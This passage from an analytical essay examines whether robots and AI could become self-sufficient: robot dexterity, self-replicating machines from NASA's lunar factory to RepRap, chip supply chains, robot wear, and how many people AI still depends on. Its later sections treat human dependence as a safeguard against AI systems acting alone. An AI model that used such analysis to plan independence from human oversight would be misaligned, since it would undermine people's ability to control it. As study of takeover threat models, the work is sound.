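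Cotra suspects that robots mainly need better brains, and several 2026 results support her. Figure raised its success rate sixfold by changing what the model had learned beforehand. Robocurve doubled its success rate without changing the arms. Nine AI models controlling the same virtual body scored from 29 to 71. Better control made a large difference in each case, so the hardware wasn't the only limit.

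They don't show how much robots could improve through better control before their hands limited them, and Tesla's engineers still find building a good hand one of their hardest problems. Four kinds of measurement would help to distinguish the limits of control from the limits of hands.

- **A skilled person controlling the same robot.** If people can do a job through the robot's own cameras and grippers after weeks of practice, and the AI can't, control is the limit. The T-shirt comparison in *π0.7* is close to this, but it used the operators' first attempts.
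- **A person holding the robot's gripper.** Teleoperators get little or no sense of force, so they might fail because of the remote controls and not the hand. Someone holding a copy of the gripper by a handle would feel the forces through it. If that person could assemble a gearbox, the gripper would be good enough mechanically.
- **The same robot with its touch sensors on and off.** Engineers could train two versions of a model on the same number of attempts, one with touch data and one without. Brooks's argument predicts a wide gap on jobs where the hand hides the object, and little or no gap on towels.
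- **Long trials with varied work.** Companies would have to publish the success rate with unfamiliar objects, the speed compared with an experienced worker, the hours between human interventions and the hours before a hand needed repair. Frequent interventions with undamaged hands would point to control or sensing, and worn-out fingers would point to hardware.

The tasks need to be unlike handling towels and T-shirts. Holson has proposed fifteen that an eight-year-old can do. In one, a robot has to hang up a man's shirt that starts with a sleeve inside out, and fasten at least one button. In another, it has to clean peanut butter off its own hand. Brooks's bag task would be a good addition. If a robot that had learned only from ordinary cameras could reach into a pocket it couldn't see and regularly take out the right object, his main claim would be wrong.

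## Self-replicating machines designed and built so far

Even a robot with skilled hands would depend on people if people still had to make its parts. Engineers have designed self-replicating machines for decades and have built several that copy themselves in a limited sense. How close each one comes to replicating without human labour depends partly on which parts it made and which parts people supplied.

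The NASA summer study of 1980, which Freitas and Gilbreath edited, proposed a development programme in four phases. They also work well as a scale for other machines:

- Phase A: a robot arm builds a duplicate of itself from supplied parts and subassemblies, copies its program into the duplicate and switches it on. The duplicate must then do the same, which the team called the Fertility Test.
- Phase B: with a wider range of supplied parts, the arm also builds useful objects.
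- Phase C: the robot receives only metal bars, sheets, ingots and similar stock. It must make every part, including the parts of the machines that make parts.
- Phase D: the system receives only ores, minerals and soil.

The team expected Phase C to be much harder than A and B, and Phase D to be the hardest. Machines that needed no human labour would have to complete Phase D, at least collectively. Nobody has yet built a machine that completes Phase C.

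### Measuring how much a machine was given

Chirikjian (2022), in *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication*, puts a number on the difference between these phases:

degree of self-replication = complexity of the whole system ÷ complexity of a supplied part

Suppose a robot consists of four identical modules, each containing 50 simple pieces, and it builds a copy of itself. The ratio of pieces in the whole robot to pieces in each supplied part is 200/50, or 4, if people supply finished modules, and 200/1, or 200, if they supply loose pieces. The copy is the same either way, but the robot does far more of the assembly when it starts from loose pieces.

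Chirikjian, a roboticist at the National University of Singapore, puts the ratio at tens or hundreds for the robots built so far. For a bacterium, it might be millions if amino acids, lipids and DNA bases count as the parts. He considers this a difference of degree, not of kind, because a bacterium also takes in complicated molecules that it didn't make.

When supplied parts vary a lot in complexity, Chirikjian suggests using the most complicated one in the ratio. A single supplied microprocessor can then greatly worsen the score of a machine that makes all its other parts. The result also depends on the measure of complexity, and he lists several, such as the number of solid pieces in a part, the energy needed to make it, or the length of the computer program that would make it. These measures could rank two machines differently, so the ratio is better for distinguishing scores in the tens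 from scores in the millions than for choosing between two laboratory robots.

Untidy parts make the job harder too. A robot that takes parts from a neat row only has to repeat a movement, while one that takes them from a heap has to find, identify and turn them. Chirikjian measures this with entropy, the standard measure of disorder:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that a part is in arrangement i. A cube lined up with a grid can sit in 24 orientations. If all are equally likely, H is log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits, and the robot has to remove that uncertainty for every cube it picks up. If the cube works in any orientation, the robot has no uncertainty to remove. Symmetrical parts make copying easier because there are fewer wrong ways to put them together.

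### NASA's lunar factory

The NASA team designed two self-replicating factories that would use lunar soil as raw material. In the first design, each factory would build three complete copies of itself and then switch to making useful products. In the second, the factory would begin as a 100-tonne seed on a disc 120 metres across and grow outwards.

In the design for a growing lunar factory, robots would first melt the surface with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs. Mining robots would dig soil around the edge and carry it to a chemical plant, which would extract metals and the other ingredients using hydrofluoric acid and other chemicals or processes. Casting machines and lasers would turn these into parts. Robots would assemble the parts into machines and install them at the edge of the factory, under a roof of solar cells.

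| Subsystem | Estimated mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Paving robots | 12 |
| Chemical processing | 15.3–76.4 |
| Making parts | 0.14–20.4 |
| Assembly, storage, transport and repair | 6.1–7.2 |
| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Solar roof | 22 |
| Navigation beacons | 1 |
| **Total** | **63–146** |

The 100-tonne figure was a compromise. It was roughly what four Apollo missions could have carried to the Moon, it fell between earlier estimates, and much of the equipment couldn't shrink much further. NASA's former administrator had also been using it in speeches.

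The team also assumed a replication time of one working year, then estimated how large each subsystem would have to be to make 100 tonnes of its own components in that time. The study's growth table counts two calendar years for each working year, presumably because solar-powered machines would stop during the long lunar night. Unpacking the seed would take another working year before copying began.

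The estimate for the machines that make parts is the least certain, and it is also where the design most needs support. Its upper figure is about 150 times its lower one, and the lower figure leaves out equipment for making electronics, estimated at 3 tonnes. Freitas and Gilbreath call the numbers crude and the design a proof of principle, which seems fair. The mass estimates show that the factory might be small enough to launch, but not that it would work.

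The team's closure calculations have a similar limit. They compare the chemical elements in lunar soil with those in the factory, which shows whether the right ingredients are there but not whether 100 tonnes of machinery could turn them into every bearing, valve and circuit. To support the claim that the factory could make all its parts, the study relies mainly on a general argument by von Tiesenhausen and Darbro, who devised the copying design. They argue that all existing machines contain a finite number of kinds of part, and one machine can often make several kinds, so a finite set of machines can make them all. That is true, but the set could be as large as the whole of Earth's industry, and the argument doesn't establish whether it would fit in four Apollo payloads.

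The team wanted to show that full autonomy was possible, but thought it might be cheaper to stop at 90–95% closure and import the remaining 5–10% from Earth. Each 100-tonne copy would then need 5 to 10 tonnes of imports, mostly vitamin parts. People might also supervise the factory from Earth or operate its machines remotely.

The team estimated that the factory's computers would need 272 billion bits of memory, or 34 gigabytes, which now fits on a cheap memory card. But nobody has written the software to run the factory.

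*Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) proposes starting with less. People would land as little as 12 tonnes of equipment over about 20 years and control it remotely at first. The equipment couldn't copy itself completely, but each generation would make more of its own parts until the industry was self-sufficient and ran itself. Depending on the assumptions, the industry would end up with anything from 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 humanoid robots to 40,000 tonnes and as many as 100,000 robots. Nobody would have to design a complete replicator in advance, which makes the plan more believable than a single landing, but people would do a lot of the work for two decades.

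### Cubes that copy themselves

The machines built so far are much simpler. *Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams, 2005) describes the best-known one, a stack of cubes that the three made with Hod Lipson at Cornell University. Each cube is about the size of a fist and has two plastic halves that swivel against each other along a diagonal cut. It also contains a microprocessor, a motor and electromagnets, according to Peter Weiss of Science News.

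To copy itself, a stack of four cubes bends over, picks up a new cube with its magnets and puts it down where the copy will stand, then adds more cubes. The Engineer explains that the half-built copy has to help by bending too, because a robot can't reach over another of the same height. Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves* reports that copying took two and a half minutes.

The robot did all the joining itself, unlike some later machines, but people put the new cubes at fixed "feeding" stations and the table supplied the electricity. With four identical modules, the robot scores about 4 on Chirikjian's ratio, regardless of how complicated each cube is inside. The cubes also arrived in known places, so the robot had little disorder to deal with. Lipson said that larger robots were possible in principle but that adding more cubes caused practical difficulties.

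The experiment showed that a physical machine can copy its own arrangement of parts. It didn't test whether a machine could make those parts, and Lipson's group didn't claim otherwise. Lipson suggested a more modest use, in which a robot on Mars would carry spare modules and replace its own broken ones.

### MIT's building blocks

Amira Abdel-Rahman and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wanted robots that could build large structures as well as other robots. Their 2022 system is built from "voxels", roughly cube-shaped blocks with a light, open lattice inside. According to *Building Momentum*, a Hackster article about the project, the connections between blocks carry power and data as well as weight. A few joined blocks can form a robot that lifts and moves other blocks.

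A robot with enough abilities can build more robots, which might be copies, larger machines or machines with new abilities. This is useful because one small robot would take a very long time to build something big. A group could spend its first hours making more builders before starting on the structure, much as a nanofactory would first need to make more of its own tiny tools.

The system depends on ready-made blocks. Plain lattice blocks should be much easier to manufacture than Cornell's cubes, but a robot also needs motors and electronics, which people have to supply. So the MIT approach makes assembly more useful without bringing the robots much closer to Phase C. It might still reduce the work a later, more complete system would have to do, because a factory that makes a few standard blocks is simpler than one that makes thousands of different parts.

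### Columbia's growing and self-repairing robots

Lipson later moved to Columbia University, where his group developed "robot metabolism". In *Robot Metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024) argue that most robots have closed bodies, which can't grow, heal or take in material as an animal can. They set two conditions for a robot to have a metabolism. It must grow without physical help except from robots made of the same components, and it must receive only energy and robots or robot parts from outside.

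The Truss Link is a bar-shaped module that weighs 280 grams and can lengthen from 28 to 43 centimetres. A magnet at each end turns freely, so two bars can connect at many angles without lining up precisely. Each bar has its own batteries. One bar can only crawl forwards and backwards, but three joined in a triangle can steer, and six can form a tetrahedron (a pyramid with four triangular faces) that topples itself over obstacles.

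In the main experiment, six separate bars formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, which joined into a flat shape. The flat shape crawled off a ledge, leaned against an obstacle and folded into a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster down a 10-degree slope.

The robots also repaired themselves in two limited ways. Some fell off a 30-centimetre ledge, came apart and put themselves back together, although several attempts failed and some bars rolled out of reach. The team deliberately kept the drop low, so no bars broke. In another test, a tetrahedron dropped a bar that had lost power and replaced it with one it had found. No robot mended a broken motor or magnet.

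An operator controlled every physical experiment through a keyboard, sometimes by starting a short program for crawling or toppling, so people did more than the word "metabolism" suggests. The team tried 37 times to fold a tetrahedron while it adjusted the ramp and the operator learned the controls. After the last adjustment, the first success came on the sixth attempt.

Wyder and colleagues also tested what would happen without an operator by sending random commands to simulated bars. The flat shape appeared in 44.3% of 2,000 twenty-minute runs, helped by starting positions that the team had chosen to match the real experiment. No run produced a tetrahedron. The team concludes that more runs would eventually have produced one, so the bars could grow even if they acted at random. That may be true, but with no successes in 2,000 runs, the chance per run is probably below about 0.15%, so the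 average wait would be at least nine days. The robots need a controller, and the group plans to train one by reinforcement learning.

In the experiment closest to replication, one robot helped to make another. A tetrahedron with a walking stick reached down through a slot in a platform, lifted one corner of a flat arrangement of bars and held it while the bars joined into a new tetrahedron. This worked in three of ten attempts with the final set-up. The new robot had six bars and its helper had seven, so it wasn't yet a copy. It would have needed to pick up another bar to help in the same way, which the earlier experiment shows is possible.

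Each bar costs more than $200 in materials, so the materials for a seven-bar robot, which can only crawl and lift, cost more than $1,400. Weight would also be a problem for larger robots, because it grows faster than the strength of the magnetic joints. Wyder and colleagues hope to make microscopic modules and build robots from millions of them. They think that human engineers won't be able to maintain the growing number of robots, and that robots will therefore have to look after themselves.

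Their argument seems strongest on repair. A robot made of a few kinds of interchangeable module needs a much smaller stock of spares, and another robot can replace a module without diagnosing the fault inside it. That could reduce the human maintenance that Lee worries about, even if ordinary factories still made the modules.

### Printers that make some of their own parts

RepRap is a 3D printer designed to print parts for more printers. Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath in England, began the project in 2005 and gave the design away. The machine melts a plastic thread and lays it down in thin layers. It can print many of the brackets, gears and other plastic pieces in its own frame.

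RepRap can't print its motors, electronics, metal rods or heating element. The owner buys those, and a person puts the printer together, adjusts it and fixes it when the plastic jams. This is almost the reverse of the Cornell robot, which did its own assembly but made none of its parts.

Counting parts overstates how much of itself RepRap can make, just as closure by mass overstates the self-sufficiency of a lunar factory. The plastic pieces are numerous but easy to make by other methods, while the motors and circuit boards come from long supply chains. The microcontroller would limit RepRap's score on Chirikjian's ratio, however many brackets the machine printed. Printing the brackets is still an advance on joining finished modules, because one general-purpose tool makes many different shapes from the same raw material.

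To go further, a system would also have to make the tools that make the missing parts. Moses, Yamaguchi and Chirikjian (2009) proposed a "cyclic fabrication system", a network of materials, tools and processes that together can make all or most of their own components. They tested parts of the idea separately. Their robot arm could handle and assemble the kind of module it was made from. They also made an electric motor largely from raw materials, and some basic manufacturing tools with a simple version of the system.

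The motor matters because RepRap has to buy its motors, and this one shows that at least a basic motor doesn't require a specialised motor factory. But separate experiments are much easier than a working loop, in which the arm would have to build a motor good enough to drive another arm, and that arm would have to build the next motor. Small errors could add up from one generation to the next, and NASA's Fertility Test would catch only those that appeared by the second copy.

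### Robots that build robots at Fanuc

Fanuc, a Japanese manufacturer of industrial robots, has for many years used robots to assemble other robots at its factories near Mount Fuji. Press reports describe parts of the operation running for up to 30 days with nobody present. These robots do useful work at commercial speed, unlike the laboratory replicators.

People still build the factories, design the robots, plan and program the production lines, maintain the equipment and deal with problems that the machines can't handle. Fanuc makes some important components itself, including motors, but depends on other companies for chips, raw materials and many precision parts. An assembly line that can run for a month without workers still needs them after that, and it would stop as soon as deliveries stopped.

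The work also suits robots unusually well. The line makes the same products repeatedly and parts arrive in known positions, so there is much less disorder than in a mine or a repair shop. Fanuc is therefore good evidence that robots can do much of the assembly in a robot factory, but it provides little evidence about the jobs around that factory.

### What people supplied in each case

The table ignores the plastic, metal and other simple materials that people also supplied, unless the machine did something with them.

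| Machine | Most complicated things supplied | What the machine does | What people still do | Nearest NASA phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornell cubes | Finished cubes with motors and processors | Joins four cubes into a copy | Refill the feeding stations and supply power | A |
| Columbia Truss Links | Finished bars with motors and batteries | Joins bars and replaces dead ones | Steer by keyboard and arrange the surroundings | Part of A |
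| MIT voxel robots | Ready-made blocks, motors and electronics | Builds structures and robots | Make and supply the components | A and B |
| Fanuc's factories | Chips and precision parts | Assembles industrial robots | Design, programming, maintenance and supply | B, at industrial scale |
| RepRap | Motors and electronics | Prints plastic parts from thread | Buy the other parts and assemble the printer | Part of C |
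| NASA lunar factory (design only) | The seed, then perhaps 5–10% of each copy | Would mine, refine, make parts and assemble them | Possibly supervise from Earth | D |

The phases describe what a machine starts from, so a machine in a higher-lettered phase doesn't always need less human work. RepRap, for example, starts from simpler material than the Cornell cubes but needs far more human help.

Forty-six years after the NASA study, nobody has completed even its third phase. This record doesn't clearly support Lee's view, because research on self-replicating machines has mostly consisted of small academic projects and nobody funded the lunar factory. The slow progress may reflect a lack of money and customers as much as the difficulty of the problem. Part of that difficulty was compactness, since a lunar factory has to fit on a few rockets, whereas the robots that Cotra and Forethought describe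 would take over an industry that already makes every part somewhere.

For those robots, the more relevant test is whether machines can replace the people at Fanuc, at its suppliers and at the suppliers' suppliers. The small replicators bear more directly on plans that start with a very small set of machines on the Moon or in a remote place on Earth. A useful next demonstration would be a modest version of Phase C, in which robots received metal stock, plastic and finished chips and had to make everything else in a second working set of machines, including the motors. If that second set then made a third without human help, this would be much better evidence about how small a nearly self-sufficient industry could be.

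## Chips, repairs and the last tasks left to people

Even if robots could turn bars of metal into everything except chips, AI systems would still depend on people for the hardware they run on. The route from the ground to an AI processor goes roughly like this:

1. Furnaces turn quartz, a common mineral, into crude silicon, and chemical plants purify it.
2. Wafer makers melt the silicon in a crucible of unusually pure quartz, pull out a single large crystal and slice it into thin discs, or wafers.
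3. In a chip factory, or "fab", machines add a thin layer of material to a wafer and cover it with a light-sensitive film. A lithography machine projects part of the circuit pattern onto the film, and other machines etch or chemically alter the areas that the pattern leaves open. They do this again for layer after layer.
4. More machines test the circuits and cut the wafer into separate chips.
5. A packaging plant joins processor chips to stacks of fast memory in a single module. TVBS describes TSMC's version of this, called CoWoS.

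Lithography is the tightest bottleneck in chipmaking. Shorter wavelengths of light can print smaller circuits. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5, according to Goldman Sachs. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the EUV machines that leading chipmakers use, according to International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) says that ASML sold 17 of them in the third quarter of 2026, which works out at about €240 million each. ASML expects demand to exceed its capacity in both 2027 and 2028. It depends on mirrors from the German firm Carl Zeiss that take months to make and align.

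Having so few suppliers makes the chain fragile, but it also leaves few places to automate. Robots that could do every job at ASML and Zeiss could make all the world's EUV machines, apart from the parts that those companies buy in. Mines and power lines would have to be automated in many more places.

### What people still do in a chip factory

In the newest fabs in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, people are "barely present" in the cleanrooms, according to Tom's Hardware's *STMicro to deploy humanoid robots to its legacy fabs in Europe*. TSMC's automatic transport system connects several of its largest fabs and works with mobile robots. But even in modern fabs, people still unpack products and move materials between floors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging*, and in older fabs they push wafers on carts.

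Much of the work left to people in chip fabs is repair, so an empty cleanroom can be misleading. Lee told Cotra his guess that most routine tasks in fabs were probably automated already and that people were there to fix the machines. Samsung's plans fit that guess. In September 2026 the company set up a permanent team to develop robots for its fabs. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung forms team dedicated to developing robots for chip plants*, the team will probably begin with maintenance, which contractors and on-site engineers do now. The location of parts and the procedures vary between types of machine, so Samsung has to standardise the work before a robot can do it.

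Dextro, a maintenance robot launched in 2024 by the etching-machine maker Lam Research, is already in use. It is an arm on a mobile base that fits replacement parts about twice as accurately as a person working by hand. Notebookcheck reports that it looks after 50 to 100 chambers, the sealed compartments where a machine processes wafers, and that each needs maintenance every month, which adds up to 600 to 1,200 services a year. However, a technician or engineer still operates the robot, according to Plant Services' *Maintenance Mindset*.

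Other robots in fabs mostly carry or inspect things. Since April 2026, two of Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robots have made more than 90,000 inspections beneath the production floors at GlobalFoundries' plants in Singapore, and 99% of their missions have succeeded, according to The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics takes Atlas into chip factories in partnership with GlobalFoundries* (2026). Somebody else has to fix the faults Spot finds. GlobalFoundries will start testing Atlas, a humanoid, in early 2027, but the two companies have not yet chosen its tasks. STMicroelectronics plans to put more than 100 humanoids into its fabs over the next few years, but their work will include loading wafers, which specialised equipment already does in newer fabs.

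Samsung and SK hynix both aim to have an autonomous fab by 2030. If they succeed, they will have automated one of the most valuable parts of the production chain well before Cotra's 2036 date. So far the evidence is mostly about the companies' plans. Exame's *Não é só o smartphone* (2026) notes that the news about Samsung's robots doesn't include how long the robots take for each operation or how often a person has to intervene.

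### If all the experts disappeared

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of people in Taiwan hold very specific tacit knowledge, such as which settings one machine needs to avoid a particular problem. If other people would struggle without that knowledge, AI systems with robots might too.

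Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI systems on this work by reinforcement learning, because automating it is profitable. Her other reply is the one she gave Collier about obscure tasks, that AI systems could relearn the work from textbooks and by trial and error.

The reply about training seems the better one for companies like TSMC. Samsung's effort to standardise its maintenance and collect data on it is an early step. AI systems also have an advantage over apprentices, because once one copy has learned a machine's quirks, every copy can have that knowledge. But the training has to happen while the experts are still there to demonstrate and correct, and it has to cover the obscure suppliers as well as the famous fabs. Lee accepts that some AI system might by then hold everything the others need, but he doesn't take it for granted.

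The AI systems would have to finish relearning by trial before their chips wore out, because they couldn't yet make replacements. Experiments would also use up wafers and spare parts. A wrong setting at one step may not cause a visible fault until many steps later, so thinking faster would help only up to a point. A stockpile of chips might last long enough if relearning took two years, but probably not if it took Lee's decades.

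China's attempt to build its own EUV machine is the closest thing to a real test. Jacobs, in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, relays a Reuters report that a laboratory in Shenzhen completed a prototype in early 2025. The team included several former ASML engineers and used parts from older ASML machines. The prototype could generate EUV light but hadn't produced a working chip. The official target for producing one was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up showed a separate light source with an output of 15 watts. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, estimates that it is three to five years from mass production and identifies power and long-term stability as the main difficulties.

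This gives Lee some support. China is a rich state and had experienced engineers and pieces of the real machine, yet it still expected to need at least three years to get from EUV light to a chip. But ASML's chief executive had said that China would need "many, many years" to get as far as it did. The Chinese team also had to replace components it couldn't buy, whereas in Lee's story all the machines are still there.

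TSMC has all the experts that Lee imagines losing, and it still needs years to bring a new fab into full production. SemiWiki quotes its chief executive, C. C. Wei, as saying that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one or two to reach full production, with "no shortcuts". An AI system that knew everything those experts know might still need most of that time.

### Whether chips would limit growth

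Binder doesn't expect chips to hold back an automated economy. In his model, robots and computer chips are a small part of what the economy has to produce, and making both ten times as expensive would slow growth only slightly.

One of Binder's readers suspected that doubling the output of advanced chips every year would be the main obstacle to doubling everything else, but still expected a fairly fast industrial explosion. Binder replied that chips were too small a share of the necessary machinery, and that expanding the industry further could make up for its long lead times. He admitted that he hadn't investigated chips in detail, and that the problem might be hidden inside a broader industry in his data. The reader wasn't convinced that money could overcome the lead times of such a complicated industry, and thought chips might become the limit at about the fourth doubling, if not the first.

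Suppose a fab takes four years from the start of construction to reach full output, in the middle of Wei's range, and chip production is to double every year. Production four years from now must be 2⁴ = 16 times today's, so fabs with 15 times today's capacity must already be under construction. The figure is seven times for a three-year lead time and 31 times for a five-year one. TSMC could make just over 17 million wafers a year in 2025, so with a four-year lead time it would need fabs for about 255 million more a year under construction. Binder's remedy is possible, but it would require a huge construction programme before the new chips brought in any revenue.

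Parts of the industry are already expanding quickly. TSMC now builds or converts nine sections of fab a year, up from an average of four, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*. TSMC expects its CoWoS packaging capacity to grow by more than 80% a year for several years, doubling in about 14 months or less. ASML had announced a 30% increase for 2028 and is looking for ways to go further. At 30% a year, doubling takes more than two and a half years. Packaging could therefore nearly keep up with an economy that doubled annually, while lithography couldn't on present plans. ASML made those plans for a market run by people, though, and might change them if it had guaranteed demand and robot labour.

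Binder's result also depends on how much computing an AI worker needs. He uses an estimate of the human brain's computing power, whose plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. At the central figure, one server with eight AI chips can replace about 130 workers. If AI needed a thousand times as much computing, replacing one worker would take nearly eight servers. These would cost over $3 million at his price of $425,000 per server, including the building and cooling. Binder concedes that growth could slow a lot in that case, though he expects costs to fall soon afterwards.

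The discussion also raised the option of using older kinds of chip. EUV may be hard to expand quickly, but DUV machines are simpler and more companies can build them. China has begun mass production of its own advanced DUV machines, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, with about five planned for 2026 and roughly 20 for 2027. They still need testing and are far behind ASML's equivalents. DUV machines can produce fairly advanced chips by exposing the same layer several times, but this takes longer and leaves more room for error.

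Older chips need more silicon and electricity for the same amount of computing. This is a drawback for a growing economy, though Binder's tenfold test suggests that it might be a tolerable one. Older chips would be even more useful for self-sufficient AI, because the machines need only some kind of chip that they can make themselves, and Cotra's test doesn't require the chips to be good. Machines could more easily take over every step of making a simpler chip with fewer suppliers, but the AI systems would have to be efficient enough to run the whole industry on such chips.

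### Robots that wear out

An electric motor spins fast but with little force, so most robot joints have a reducer, a gearbox that reduces the speed and increases the force. Every movement rubs the gear teeth together and loads the bearings. As the teeth wear, the joint develops play, and the hand no longer stops exactly where the controller sends it. Cables that bend with the joint eventually break, batteries hold less charge, and the fingers' soft surfaces wear through.

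To repair a faulty joint without people, machines would have to detect the fault, identify the part that caused it, get a spare, fit it and recalibrate the joint. Detection is probably the easiest step, since a worn joint tends to draw more current, run hotter or miss its target. GlobalFoundries already uses readings that the robot Spot takes at thousands of inspection points to service equipment before it fails. Fitting the spare requires dexterity that robots still lack.

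Recent endurance tests have been too short to show much about wear. Hankyung's *챗GPT보다 어려운 휴머노이드…미국vs중국, ‘로봇 두뇌’ 전쟁* describes three humanoids that took turns sorting parcels for 200 hours, an average of about 67 working hours each. They handled 249,560 parcels and walked to their chargers when their batteries ran low. Eight wheeled robots from the Chinese company AgiBot worked on a tablet production line for ten hours a day over six days, with a reported success rate of 99.99%. These are good results for control, but a month of continuous use, which Musk worried Optimus might not survive, is about 730 hours, and the Sawyer arm that Brooks described had run for more than 35,000.

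If robots repair each other, how durable they must be depends on how long repairs take. Suppose a robot runs for T hours between breakdowns and each repair takes r hours of another robot's time. Repairs then use a fraction r/T of all robot working hours. With a breakdown every week and a four-hour repair, that is 4/168, or about 2.4%. If robots broke down every day and repairs took 12 hours, repairs would use half of all working hours.

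Lee's robot, with an elbow motor that fails every week, isn't so bad by this measure, apart from the work of making replacement motors. A million such robots would need 52 million new elbow motors a year, and r has to include the hours that robots spend making each one, starting with mining the raw materials. Lee says that if AI systems needed only a thousand bodies, they could manage with robots that broke down weekly by constantly repairing or replacing them. Durability is so important because they would need many millions.

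The same reasoning gives a rough minimum for a robot's working life, because a robot has to do more work before it is scrapped than it takes to build its replacement. At $30 an hour, a $30,000 robot can't have taken more than about 1,000 hours of human work to build, counting everyone from the miner to the assembler, because their wages are part of its price. Lower wages abroad could raise that limit to 3,000 hours. If robots did that work at a person's pace, a robot that lasted one month would wear out before it had done enough work to replace itself, while one that lasted as long as the Sawyer would do more than ten times the work needed. At $200,000, closer to what humanoids cost now, the minimum at $30 an hour rises to nearly 7,000 hours, or nine months without a break.

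Robots should be easier to repair than most things, because thousands of them are identical and designers can make a worn joint easy to remove. A repair robot could swap the whole arm and send the faulty one to a workshop, much as Columbia's modular robots replace a dead bar. Standard parts would also help, because a self-replicating industry would have fewer different parts to make. Robots from different makers often need their own batteries and charging stations. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron have taken a modest step by starting work on a common standard for chargers in their fabs.

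### One task in 20

Binder's claim that production could grow 20-fold with people still doing one task in 20 holds only if any worker can do any of the remaining tasks. In practice, output is limited by whichever of those tasks has the fewest people available to do it. If 10,000 people now do an essential kind of machine repair, and retraining could raise this to 30,000 within a few years, production that depends on the repair could only triple in that time, however many people from other occupations were looking for work.

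AI coaching would make the assumption more realistic. A person with a headset could probably learn to clear a jammed conveyor in a day, but a job that relies on years of experience with one machine would take longer to teach. Location is a similar problem, because Lee's leftover tasks are scattered, and mining 20 times as much copper would probably require more mines in more remote places. Mining companies already pay people to travel to such sites, so the travel would likely raise costs and slow things down without stopping them.

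Binder also expects AI to have automated the remaining tasks by the time production has grown 20-fold. That takes 4.3 doublings, which at his rate of roughly one a year would be a little over four years after rapid growth began. If AI hadn't automated those tasks by then, production could grow only as fast as the supply of people for the hardest one. Anyone expecting explosive growth would be seriously disappointed, but the economy would still be 20 times its old size.

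Self-sufficiency is a stricter test than growth, because machines would have to do even the last few tasks without people. Cotra points out in Planned Obsolescence that removing people has always cut the output of every major sector by 100%. Farms depend heavily on tractors and combine harvesters, but these would stand idle without people. She uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines could first produce something by themselves, however badly. Output wouldn't always stop as soon as people were gone, though. A chamber in an etching machine needs attention within about a month, while a telephone pole can stand for decades. A leftover task would therefore be fatal only if whatever it maintains failed before machines had learned to do the task or found a way to do without it. Cotra allows for this when she says that AI systems that lost their human power-station crews might find a creative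 solution.

Lee's list of leftover tasks looks less daunting for a world without people. Such a world wouldn't need the houses and paper that much logging supplies, or the connections to people's homes that many telephone poles carry. Mines are harder to dismiss, although stockpiles and scrap metal could delay the need for them. The most dangerous tasks for machines to depend on people for would be frequent, skilled repairs to equipment with no substitute. Parts of a chip factory fit that description better than a crawl space does.

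### How many people AI depends on

Cotra's guess of tens of millions of people isn't based on data, and she says she doesn't know the number. Lee says his own figure for a heavily automated civilisation might be millions or hundreds of millions.

Part of the difficulty is deciding whom to count. Collier told Cotra that she found it hard to separate the chips and energy that support AI from the rest of the economy. Suppose a power station with 500 staff sends 2% of its electricity to data centres. AI depends on ten of the staff by share of output, but the station might not run with only ten, so all 500 could be necessary. The people who grow food for the staff and treat them when they are ill arguably belong in the total as well. If so, the total could fall faster than the number of jobs in fabs and power stations, because replacing a worker with a robot would also remove the need for some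 of the people who support that worker.

Cotra would like somebody to map the whole chain, recording what people and machines each do at every step, such as making chips at TSMC or generating power. The map would show how many bodies, machines and power plants an AI population of millions requires, and how many people could die today without affecting that population. Repeating the exercise every year would test her forecast, because if she is right, machines of some kind should be taking over more of the steps.

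As well as a headcount, the map would need to record how long each job takes to learn, how many separate places it happens in, and how soon something would fail if nobody did it. A thousand people who can each be replaced after a day's training are a much weaker safeguard against AI systems acting alone than a thousand who each know one machine. Chip factories would be a sensible place to start, because there are few of them and their owners already track every wafer. By 2030 it should be possible to check whether contractors still come in every month to service the machines in Samsung's "autonomous" fabs.

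## How fast a robot workforce could grow

Once robots could do all of these jobs, building enough of them would still take time. While people ran the factories, growth would depend on how quickly they could build new plants and find parts. If machines did all the work, it would depend on how long the existing mines, power stations and machine tools took to produce a second set. People use "robot doubling time" for both kinds of growth, but the evidence for each is quite different.

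### Shipments, capacity and targets

Denain and Rivière, writing for Epoch AI in April 2026, estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. They don't trust that trend, because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. Customers buy four-legged robots for inspection and security work. Companies made about 81,000 of these in 2025, and output had been doubling every ten months. Companies make 570,000 robot arms a year, but at the recent pace that output takes eight years to double.

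Humanoid robot shipments rose again in 2026. According to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, AgiBot shipped about 8,400 in the first half of the year, or 44% of the world total, and Unitree shipped about 5,900. AgiBot's share implies a world total of roughly 19,000 in six months. Morgan Stanley counted 13,000 to 16,000 for all of 2025, according to *China now builds almost every humanoid robot* (Stanciuc, 2026).

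China expects to make more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026. To do so, its companies would have to make over four times as many in the second half of the year as the whole world shipped in the first. Cheap consumer models may account for part of the increase. The Chinese company PrimeBOT says it took two weeks to make its second 5,000 "personal robots", which start at about $3,000. If official counts include machines like these, the number of humanoids is a poor measure of how much manual work robots could do.

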